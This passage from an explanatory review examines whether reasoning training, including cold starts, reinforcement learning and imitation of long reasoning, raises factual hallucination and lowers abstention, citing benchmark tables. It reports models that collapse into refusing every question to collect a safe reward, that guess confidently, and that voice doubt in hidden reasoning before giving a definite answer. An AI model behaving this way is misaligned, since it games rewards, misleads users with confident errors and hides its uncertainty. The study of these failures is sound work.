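(The paper's table describes the distilled model as the 7B version, while its text names the 32B version.)

Both single-stage models got stuck more often than the two-stage model, but only DeepMath-Zero had a clearly higher rate of mismatches. With only one model per recipe, we can't tell whether the recipe or something particular to each model caused these differences. Yao and colleagues report that two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, showed neither behavior. This is unsurprising, since a model that writes little or no reasoning has few chances to repeat or contradict it.

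The two behaviors also can't account for all the lost accuracy. DeepMath-Zero failed on 65.6% of TriviaQA questions. If 19% of those failures involved one of the two behaviors, the behaviors affected about 12.5% of all questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, more than 7 points of its 20-point drop would remain unexplained.

By the same calculation, DeepMath-Zero repeated itself on about 17% of all SimpleQA questions, yet it scored slightly higher than its base model. Since the base model answered only 5.3% of the questions correctly, most of the repetition must have occurred on questions that the base model also missed. Repetition may often be a result of lacking the answer rather than the cause of the error.

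A loop that never ends also differs from a false answer, because it frustrates the user, who gets no answer, but doesn't mislead them. Yao and colleagues still count such cases as hallucinations. A mismatch like the Fred Hager reply is a factual hallucination in the ordinary sense, but mismatches made up less than 5% of the wrong answers from each of the three models.

Yao and colleagues used SimpleQA's grading instructions, which include a "not attempted" grade, but they published only accuracy, so their results don't separate false answers from missing ones. This matters most for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, whose TriviaQA score fell by 30 points. The model may have given false answers to all the additional questions it missed, or it may have failed to produce a usable answer to most of them.

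### How far the weights moved

New training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If single-stage training changed the weights more aggressively, it might simply have erased facts. Yao and colleagues checked this by calculating the average absolute difference between each weight in a reasoning model and the same weight in its base model:

average change = (1/*N*) × Σ |new weight − old weight|

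*N* is the number of weights. They report the result for four models.

| Model | Average change in weights (hundredths) | Change in TriviaQA accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero | 0.0040 | −20.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.1590 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.3374 | −5.7 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 1.1529 | +2.7 |

GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights moved almost 300 times as far as DeepMath-Zero's, yet its accuracy rose while DeepMath-Zero's fell sharply. So a model doesn't lose facts simply in proportion to how much its weights change. Forgetting could still play a part, because a small change to some weights may do more damage than a large change to others.

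Yao and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the size of the weight change explains hallucination. They argue in their discussion that it can't fully do so, but suggest in their conclusion that single-stage models may hallucinate because their weights changed less. A comparison of four models from different families, trained on different data, can't support the second claim.

DeepMath-Zero's tiny change makes it plausible that the model still holds most of the facts and that training altered how it retrieves or presents them. Yao and colleagues also found that confidence matched accuracy less well in the single-stage models they checked, but somewhat better in GLM-4-Z1-32B.

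### Other differences between the groups

Yao and colleagues didn't train any models because they couldn't afford to. They acknowledge that the models' original training text, instruction data and training schedules could all have affected the results, and they call for studies with stricter controls. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists the paper as a 2025 preprint.

One problem is that the groups have different points of comparison, and none of the four two-stage models is compared with its true starting checkpoint. For three of them, Yao and colleagues used a sibling model or the same model with its reasoning switched off. For the fourth, GLM-4-Z1-32B, they used a base model from the same series. But according to the model card, *GLM-Z1-32B-0414*, the developer built the reasoning model from GLM-4-32B-0414, which had already been through preference training and other post-training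 for coding, instruction following and function calling. The measured gain therefore includes the effects of that earlier training.

By contrast, the paper lists a base model as the counterpart of every single-stage model. Qwen3-32B did better on both tests with reasoning switched on than with it off, while Qwen3-14B had mixed results against its base model. Yao and colleagues put the two models in different groups because Qwen3-14B is distilled. But the different comparisons could also explain why their results differ, and testing Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off would have helped settle this.

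The three worked examples that Yao and colleagues put in the prompts may have favored the base models too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reports that worked examples consistently make R1 perform worse. If the models that learned from R1's reasoning share this weakness, the examples would have hurt them in those comparisons while helping the base models.

The models also differ in how much other training they received. Yao and colleagues note that developers usually apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model to make an intermediate model, then use its reasoning as training material. The two-stage models are finished products. For R1, the cold start and the first round of reinforcement learning were only half of the process. DeepSeek then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 200,000 were unrelated to reasoning, including some factual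 questions and answers. A second round of reinforcement learning followed, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

### What happened inside DeepSeek's pipeline

DeepSeek published SimpleQA scores for several checkpoints from R1's training. It also tested R1-Zero, a separate model it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the same base model. Comparing these models is a better test of whether the harm depends on the sequence of training stages than comparing models from different developers.

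| Checkpoint | Most recent training stage | SimpleQA, correct |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with no cold start | 30.3% |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold start | 17.8% |
| R1 Dev2 | First reinforcement learning | 28.2% |
| R1 Dev3 | Second supervised fine-tuning | 24.9% |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning | 30.1% |

R1-Zero, which skipped the cold start, scored about the same as R1, which is evidence against the view that leaving out the cold start harms factual accuracy. Accuracy was lowest straight after the cold start, and the two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it by 10.4 and 5.2 points. It fell after the second round of supervised fine-tuning even though the data included factual questions, so practice with such questions doesn't obviously explain R1's result either.

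These figures are hard to reconcile with a general rule that reinforcement learning needs a cold start to avoid factual harm. But they don't show that R1-Zero improved on its base model, because DeepSeek's comparison of the stages omits that model. The figures also count only correct answers, so extra guessing could explain some of the gains.

Results on a Chinese version of SimpleQA are less clear. R1-Zero scored 66.4%, while R1 scored 66.9% before its last round of reinforcement learning and 63.7% after it. That round also rewarded harmlessness, so extra refusals may explain some of the drop.

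R1-Zero may have done so well because of its size. Among the three models that Yao and colleagues tested without a cold start, the two with 7 billion parameters lost 29.9 and 20.1 points on TriviaQA, while the one with 32 billion lost only 5.6. R1-Zero, which shares its base model with DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion. But these models also differ in their training data and settings, so this explanation is only a guess.

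### Experiments that add or remove the cold start

Several 2026 papers vary the cold start within a single experiment, which Yao and colleagues could not do. None repeats the exact test needed to check the sequence claim, which would combine outcome rewards for mathematics with separate counts of right, wrong and abstained answers to factual questions. Most are more informative about whether training runs smoothly than about this claim.

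The closest paper is *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which tried to reproduce KnowRL. This method uses a cold start followed by GRPO, with a reward that includes +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. It also rewards correct formatting and checks facts in the reasoning. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, is ten times higher in the released code than in the published paper.

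| | Lower learning rate, from the paper | Higher learning rate, from the code |
|---|---|---|
| With cold start | Did not collapse | Collapsed |
| Without cold start | Collapsed | Collapsed |

The models seem to have collapsed into refusing to answer, which earned a safe +1. Training held up only with both the cold start and the lower rate. (The two versions also differed in the number of weights being trained, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.)

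But the model that didn't collapse was not especially truthful. It refused only about 0.2% of the time, and its average reward was about −0.64, lower than it would have earned by refusing every question. The cold start may have removed most of the refusals. In a separate check on 300 questions, the researchers' first cold-start model refused 3.7% of the time, down from 22.7% before the cold start. If a model rarely refuses, reinforcement learning has few refusals to reinforce, even when the reward favors them. So although the cold start prevented over-abstention in this experiment, it may also have stopped the model from learning to abstain at all.

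*InftyThink+* (2026), a paper on very long reasoning, also found that reinforcement learning collapsed without a cold start. The researchers repeated the run with identical settings, and it collapsed again. However, they were testing reasoning, not factual recall.

Two other experiments found less benefit from a cold start. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching for information. Models reached similar final accuracy with or without a cold start, although those without one sometimes broke down and produced garbled commands. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos and got worse results with a cold start. The model scored 67.1% on one test before this training, 71.2% after reinforcement learning alone, and 64.3% after a cold start followed by reinforcement learning.

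These experiments give some support to part of the explanation from Yao and colleagues, who suspected that models without a cold start do badly because reinforcement learning is unstable. A cold start often does make it more stable, but a stable run does not necessarily produce a more factual model. The video result also suggests that poor or unsuitable examples can do lasting harm.

### Whether later stages help or hurt

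*Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested checkpoints from three successive training stages of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an openly documented model. Training on preferred responses increased the number of supported claims and the number of refusals. The reinforcement learning that followed raised the share of claims that were supported. This fits the view that reinforcement learning does no harm after suitable preparation.

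*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports the opposite trend in models based on Mistral and Llama. Across 22,267 questions at each stage, preference training and reinforcement learning increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that becomes more certain about everything will make more confident errors even if its total number of errors stays the same. But the increase in confident errors is evidence against the idea that a full sequence of training stages protects a model from every kind of factual harm.

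The subject matter of the training may matter more than the order of its stages. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning as ways to improve factual recall. Reinforcement learning raised TriviaQA accuracy from 63.5% to 69.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.4% to 59.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, while supervised fine-tuning lowered Llama's accuracy to 62.4%. SimpleQA accuracy hardly changed in any of the three models the paper tested. DeepMath-Zero, which was also trained from a model called Qwen2.5-7B, lost 20 points on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two studies used different setups, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast makes it doubtful that reinforcement learning alone caused the loss.

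Surveys report the sequence claim differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites Yao and colleagues as evidence that reasoning models consistently hallucinate more, but omits the group that improved. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the matter debated, because Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after supervised fine-tuning. Li and Ng's paper, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), uses three other hallucination tests and includes distilled models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the order of the stages either.

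Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. They point out that data, rewards and optimization methods vary together across the 12 pairs. They also searched 58 sources for a controlled comparison in which one specific change both improved reasoning and made a model less factual. They found none, but they stress that this doesn't show there is no harm.

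Researchers could run a closer test with models that already exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes OLMo 3 models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base. One went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, while others had reinforcement learning alone. Comparing them would remove differences in developer, size and original training text, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the cold start, because the first model also had preference training.

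## The view that reasoning helps recall, and what longer reasoning does

DeepMath-Zero probably still held most of the TriviaQA facts it failed to recall after training. Several research groups argue that writing out reasoning makes such failures rarer, even when a question needs no logical steps. If they are right, reasoning should reduce factual hallucination, at least for facts the model has stored.

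### Facts that a direct answer misses

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) separated facts that a model never stored from facts it stored but can't retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had a language model write ten questions about each. To test storage, they gave the model being tested the original article up to the point where the fact appears, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction asks where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club), and a question in the other asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

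The model answered each question eight times, and the researchers scored the question as follows:

score = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + wrong answers)

A fact counts as stored if the model scores above 0.5 on either storage task. It counts as known only if the model scores above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The researchers tested storage only with reasoning switched off, and tested recall with it off and on.

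The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without reasoning, but only 11–12% with it. In models trained to reason, switching reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. It recovered at most 20% of the facts not stored, so the models were probably retrieving the answers and not just guessing better.

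Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

The score leaves out abstentions, so a model that abstained seven times and was right once would get a perfect score. But abstentions and other replies the researchers couldn't grade made up less than 5% of the total, so most of the recovered facts replaced wrong answers. This is good evidence for the favorable view. The 40–65% figure may be slightly high, because some facts near the 0.5 threshold would have crossed it on a second run without reasoning.

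### Why reasoning might help

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how reasoning helps recall. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?", and collected 100 answers to each question.

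The main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both tests, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact, and the more complex ones didn't benefit more, so breaking questions into steps can't explain most of the gain.

However, pass@k is a poor guide to hallucination. A model that answers a question correctly only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts, but a user who asks once will rarely get the correct answer. Accuracy on a single attempt matters more for measuring hallucination, and the paper reports it for several experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

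| What the model wrote before answering | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated to the length of its reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Its own reasoning, keeping only chains whose stated facts were all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

(The last two rows leave out 25 of the SimpleQA Verified questions and 39 of the EntityQuestions ones.)

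The second row is surprising because the model still achieved about three-quarters or more of the single-attempt gain when Gekhman and colleagues replaced its reasoning with meaningless filler. Their explanation is that a model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or fragment of a word), so extra tokens allow more computation before the answer. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the gain doesn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode.

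The content of the reasoning also helps. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had stated while reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off. This worked better than filler of the same length. For example, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the 10th king of Nepal when it answered directly, but correctly named Birendra after receiving a list of earlier kings. In a stricter test that removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less but still worked better than filler.

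Gekhman and colleagues call this effect "factual priming" and attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to it. That may be true for pass@k, but the table suggests that extra computation matters more than priming on a single attempt.

Priming can also do harm, because the model must recall the helpful facts itself and may get them wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in each chain. On SimpleQA Verified, chains with only correct facts ended in a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. The gap was wider on EntityQuestions, at 71.1% compared with 32.2%.

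Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains written for the same question. They plotted the success rate of chains with false facts against that of chains without them, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean no effect. This is weaker evidence than the raw gap because some of the rates come from as few as ten chains, and random error in such small samples can lower a fitted line's slope even when there is no effect.

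### Whether reinforcement learning can improve recall

Switching reasoning on and off tests the effect of writing out the reasoning, but not the effect of training, because both modes share the same training. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, also examined training, first by comparing eight reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%, while its instruction-tuned counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, scored 54.1%.

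They then told both models to work through the code system before answering. To identify code 57.95, for instance, a model would recall the chapter, then the range 57.0–57.99, then the specific procedure. V3's score rose to 71.7% and R1's only to 79.2%, which cut the gap from 23.7 points to 7.5. V3 must therefore have already held much of the relevant knowledge, although a model can do well on a multiple-choice test by recalling just enough to rule out the wrong options.

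The advantage isn't universal. The two DeepSeek-V3.1 variants both scored 42.9% on PopQA, an open-ended test of lesser-known facts. When models had to find the category that two patent codes share, V3 recalled short paths through the hierarchy better than R1, while R1 did better on longer paths. That comparison used only 20 questions at each length.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so they also ran a training experiment. They collected PopQA facts that a model got wrong in three separate runs. They trained the model on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of text, which it had probably never seen. They then tested it on facts whose subject and answer often appeared together, so the model had probably seen them but couldn't retrieve them. The two sets covered different kinds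 of relationship.

| Training method (Qwen3-8B-Instruct) | Test facts recalled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers | 0.96% |
| Fine-tuning once on the model's own correct responses | 2.40% |
| Fine-tuning repeatedly on newly generated correct responses | 9.62% |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 10.1% |

Reinforcement learning also raised recall from 0% to 7.05% in the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to only 0.64%. The improvement seems to come from having the model keep generating and learning from new attempts. Making below-average responses less likely, which GRPO also does, added almost nothing.

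This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage factual recall, but it doesn't show that the training is harmless overall. Accuracy on every test fact started at zero, so the test could record gains but not losses. About nine in ten of the facts still weren't recalled after training, and the results don't separate wrong answers from abstentions among those failures.

The training used factual questions, whereas most reasoning models learn mainly from mathematics and code. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to think this difference matters. The paper tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-style questions, and concluded that they don't reason in the best way for recall unless the prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. It proposes using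 reinforcement learning to teach this kind of recall directly.

### Counting the wrong answers

None of these recall studies reports separately how reasoning changes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) does this for six models on 800 SimpleQA questions. The table shows percentages with reasoning off and then on. The first two columns come from the paper, and the others are calculated from them.

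| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 5 → 10 |
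| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 8 → 9 |

GPT-5 provides the strongest support for reasoning, which doubled its right answers and reduced its wrong ones. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about 10 more right answers per 100 questions but also 19 more wrong ones, because it attempted many more questions and was hardly more reliable on those it attempted. Gekhman and colleagues found clear gains in accuracy with this same model. Qwen3-8B recalled slightly less with reasoning on, but its wrong answers fell by 47 points because it abstained far more often.

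Reasoning reduced wrong answers in four of the six models, but both Qwen models erred less because they abstained more often, not because they recalled more. On accuracy alone, the Qwen models got slightly worse and Gemini got much better.

The comparison has some problems. Reasoning doesn't switch off completely in the two GPT-5 models, so the researchers used the "minimal" setting. Claude's prompts differed between the two conditions, and the one with reasoning told it to use its whole thinking allowance. The researchers told the other models to say "I don't know" if unsure, but left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude because it made both abstain on more than 80% of questions.

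### Three meanings of length

The reasoning in these tests was short, averaging between about 190 and 620 tokens. Whether a model benefits from reasoning for longer is a separate question. Reasoning may be longer because an experimenter set a larger budget for it, because the question is hard, or because training gave the model a habit of writing at length about everything. Only experiments that set the budget can show that length itself changes the answers.

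Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on easy questions and gets 80% right, and writes 3,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 20% right. Longer reasoning would then correlate with errors. But if the model would have got only 10% of the hard questions right with 500 tokens, the extra reasoning doubled its score on them. Comparing a reasoning model with a predecessor that writes less doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

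### When the experimenter sets the budget

Zhao and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in 14 models on three sets of factual questions. They changed the effort setting in some models and the limit on thinking tokens in others. For the rest, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning.

Accuracy didn't rise consistently with longer reasoning in most of the models. For example, o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. The share of wrong answers changed more, in both directions. On SimpleQA it rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

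Most of this change came from differences in how often the models abstained. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers were on questions where the model had abstained at low effort. Of the questions Grok-3 mini answered wrongly at low effort but not at high effort, it abstained on 93.1% at high effort and answered 6.9% correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on 88.8% of the corresponding questions.

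The gpt-oss-20b result resembles the change from o1 to o3, where the newer model attempted more questions and made more errors. But the gpt-oss-20b weights stayed the same, and only the effort setting changed. The same pattern could therefore appear between two releases simply because the newer model reasons for longer by default, even if further reinforcement learning had not otherwise changed its willingness to guess.

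Zhao and colleagues think that long reasoning can lead a model to answer with a guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005". It then described sources it couldn't consult, expressed more confidence, and gave 2005 as its answer, which was wrong. At low reasoning effort, it had abstained on the same question.

They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. Their claim that wrong answers appear earlier with more reasoning is true only relative to the total length. If the high-effort reasoning is eight times longer, the wrong answer first appears after about three times as many tokens. The figures are consistent with a model that settles on an answer and then keeps writing about it, but they don't show that it settles sooner.

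Changing a reasoning budget can also change more than the length of the reasoning. With a limit of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 models often couldn't finish reasoning, and they tended to abstain when they didn't finish. Raising the limit let them finish and guess. Adding "Wait" might encourage a model to doubt its answer, which could be why R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained more. These experiments therefore support causal claims about particular ways of lengthening reasoning, but not a general claim about the number of tokens.

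The filler experiment avoids both problems because its text has no content. The filler's benefit on SimpleQA Verified grew until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, so more computation seems to help recall only up to a point.

Using the extra computation for separate attempts had a more consistent effect. When Zhao and colleagues took the most common answer from up to 15 attempts, wrong answers fell in all five models they tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the avoided errors again became abstentions. This agrees with the experiment in which commercial models answered twice and abstained if the answers differed.

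### Why accuracy levels off

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Without a search tool, reasoning can only rework information that the model already holds. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers and the model's weights contain an amount of information *I* about the right one. Then, however long the model reasons:

chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) ÷ log *m*

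For a birthday that the model never saw in training, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the chance of failure is at least 88%. The bound is loose, since a blind guess would fail 99.7% of the time. It also counts an abstention as a failure, so it doesn't directly measure hallucination. But if a model can't get more answers right and longer reasoning makes it attempt more questions, it must give more wrong answers.

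This is consistent with the evidence that reasoning helps recall. When the weights contain a fact that a direct answer misses, *I* is large and reasoning can help recall it. A few hundred tokens may be enough to recall most of the facts the model can reach, which would explain why turning reasoning on often improves accuracy but extending it usually doesn't.

To test this idea, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a search tool and asked it questions that require hard-to-find information. As the model reasoned more, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, its accuracy did not change when it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

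### Length on unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues tested s1.1 on AbstentionBench, stopping its reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it answer. Accuracy on answerable questions rose as the limit increased. Abstention on unanswerable questions stayed about the same in GSM8K-Abstain, which consists of school math problems with the background removed, and fell in UMWP. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B showed the same overall trend, while changing o1's effort setting gave mixed results.

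They suggest that a badly specified reward has biased reasoning models towards definite answers. The distilled Llama model had no reinforcement learning of its own, so this can't directly explain its behaviour, but it could have picked up the bias by imitating R1.

Models also write more when a question lacks necessary information. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 school math problems and compared models' responses to the incomplete and complete versions.

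| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the two models that are not reasoning models, wrote about the same amount whether or not the problem was missing a number. The reasoning models wrote between 2.4 and 4.4 times as much when the number was missing, but most of them abstained less often than those two. All six models abstained on fewer than 2% of the complete problems, so the two models' higher abstention rates don't come from abstaining on everything.

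The experimenters didn't set these lengths, so the table can't show that writing more made the models abstain less. The models probably wrote more because of the missing number, as they kept rereading the problem and guessing what the user meant. o1 more than doubled its output length but abstained more than any other model in the table.

The response length a model learns in training doesn't reliably predict abstention either. s1.1, which was built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, abstained on only 16.0% of these school problems, against 44.0% for the original model. But on a smaller set of competition problems with missing information, both abstained 15.4% of the time, even though s1.1 wrote about 18 times as much.

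### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Fan and colleagues report that reasoning models often notice early that a problem is missing information but don't commit to that conclusion. The models keep working on the problem and may end with a definite answer. A user who sees only that answer can't tell that the model questioned the problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same thing across a wider range of questions. Their judge normally reads only the final response, but in one test they also gave it the reasoning, and it found more expressions of uncertainty, including when the final response was definite. By their broad definition of abstention, some models abstained in their reasoning and then answered anyway.

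These doubts are weak evidence that a model's final answer is wrong, which limits their use in deciding when it should abstain. When the judge read the reasoning, it also labelled more responses to answerable questions as abstentions. The problem was worst for models such as s1.1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticize their own work. Such models may express doubt even on questions they can answer correctly.

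## Whether reinforcement learning or imitation of long reasoning is responsible

s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B are instruction-tuned models that were trained further to imitate long reasoning written by another model, not to produce it through reinforcement learning. Results from models like these still appear as evidence that reinforcement learning makes models hallucinate. If imitation alone can increase hallucination as well, the reward can't be the only cause, and changing it may not remove the problem.

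### Abstention after imitation

The table gives the averages that Kirichenko and colleagues found for both models and their starting models across the AbstentionBench datasets.

| Starting model → reasoning model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct → s1.1 32B | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

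The paper reports that abstention fell by 24% on average. This figure must mean percentage points, because the two models' scores fell by 20 and 28 points. In relative terms, the models abstained 30% and 39% less often.

Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. In one problem, the researchers removed the details that came before the question, which was how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving when it is 3 meters above the ground. Although s1.1 identified the ladder's length as missing, it still gave a definite answer.

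When the models in the study abstained, they were nearly always right to, and a combined score that also penalizes needless abstention fell too. So the training doesn't seem to have simply corrected a tendency to abstain too often.

The testing procedure may have exaggerated the drop. The researchers gave each reasoning model about 4,000 tokens for its reasoning, then closed the reasoning and added a cue such as "Final Answer:" before the model replied. The cue encourages a definite answer, and the instruction-tuned models replied without it. The cue probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Fan and colleagues also found that s1.1 abstained much less often than its starting model on school math problems.

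OpenAI's o1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, the same rate as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and close to GPT-4o's 69%. A model can therefore go through reinforcement learning for reasoning and still abstain about as often as an ordinary chatbot. This doesn't show that o1's training was harmless, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare the model with its starting checkpoint.

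### Why imitation can discourage abstention

Supervised fine-tuning makes each example response more probable. Suppose a model abstains a share *a* of the time on a certain kind of question, and the training example gives an answer. The probability that the model produces the example is then

(1 − *a*) × *r*

where *r* is the chance that it writes that exact response when it attempts the question. Lowering *a* always makes the example more probable. If the model goes from abstaining half the time to abstaining a tenth of the time, the probability rises by 80%, whether or not the model could have solved the problem itself.

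Imitation therefore pushes the model to answer even problems it never solves, which an outcome reward doesn't do directly. *TruthRL* (2025), a paper on training models to be truthful, similarly argues that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to answer even when unsure. It adds that ordinary reinforcement learning isn't designed to teach a model to abstain either.

The effect of imitation depends on what the examples contain. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested the supervised stages of four methods for making models more factual, before any reinforcement learning. The table shows results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other figures.

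| Supervised stage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 11.1% | 86.0% |
| KnowRL | 2.9% | 14.0% | 83.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.4% | 53.0% | 41.6% |
| FAITH | 4.6% | 95.3% | 0.1% |

After FAITH's supervised stage, the model almost never abstained. Per 100 questions, it gave about one more right answer and 80 more wrong ones. The incentive argument predicts this pattern for outcome rewards, but this stage used no reward. FLAME's supervised stage had the opposite effect, slightly raising abstention and reducing errors. Neither method is designed to teach long mathematical reasoning, so these results show that imitation can raise or lower abstention, but not how it affected s1.1.

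### The reinforcement stage in Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 checkpoints allow a more direct test of reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the series at two sizes.

| Checkpoint | 8B: abstained | 8B: correct | 70B: abstained | 70B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
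| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Reinforcement learning lowered abstention by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger one. The paper gives these scores to the nearest point, so the larger model's drop could be close to zero. Both models still abstained more often than their base models. Abstention fell by 20 and 28 points in the two models trained by imitation.

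The researchers suggest that a clear-cut reward for correct answers makes a model worse at handling uncertainty. That may be right, but the effect here is small. Training also rewarded following instructions, so a stronger tendency to do what the user asks could have caused part of the effect.

Supervised fine-tuning did more damage on one important kind of question, where the context lacks a needed detail. The 8B model abstained much less often on these questions after that stage, even though it abstained more often on most other kinds. The researchers think the training data may have contained too few examples with missing details.

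The gains from the earlier stages may look larger than they are because Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline. AbstentionBench includes other questions from the same collection.

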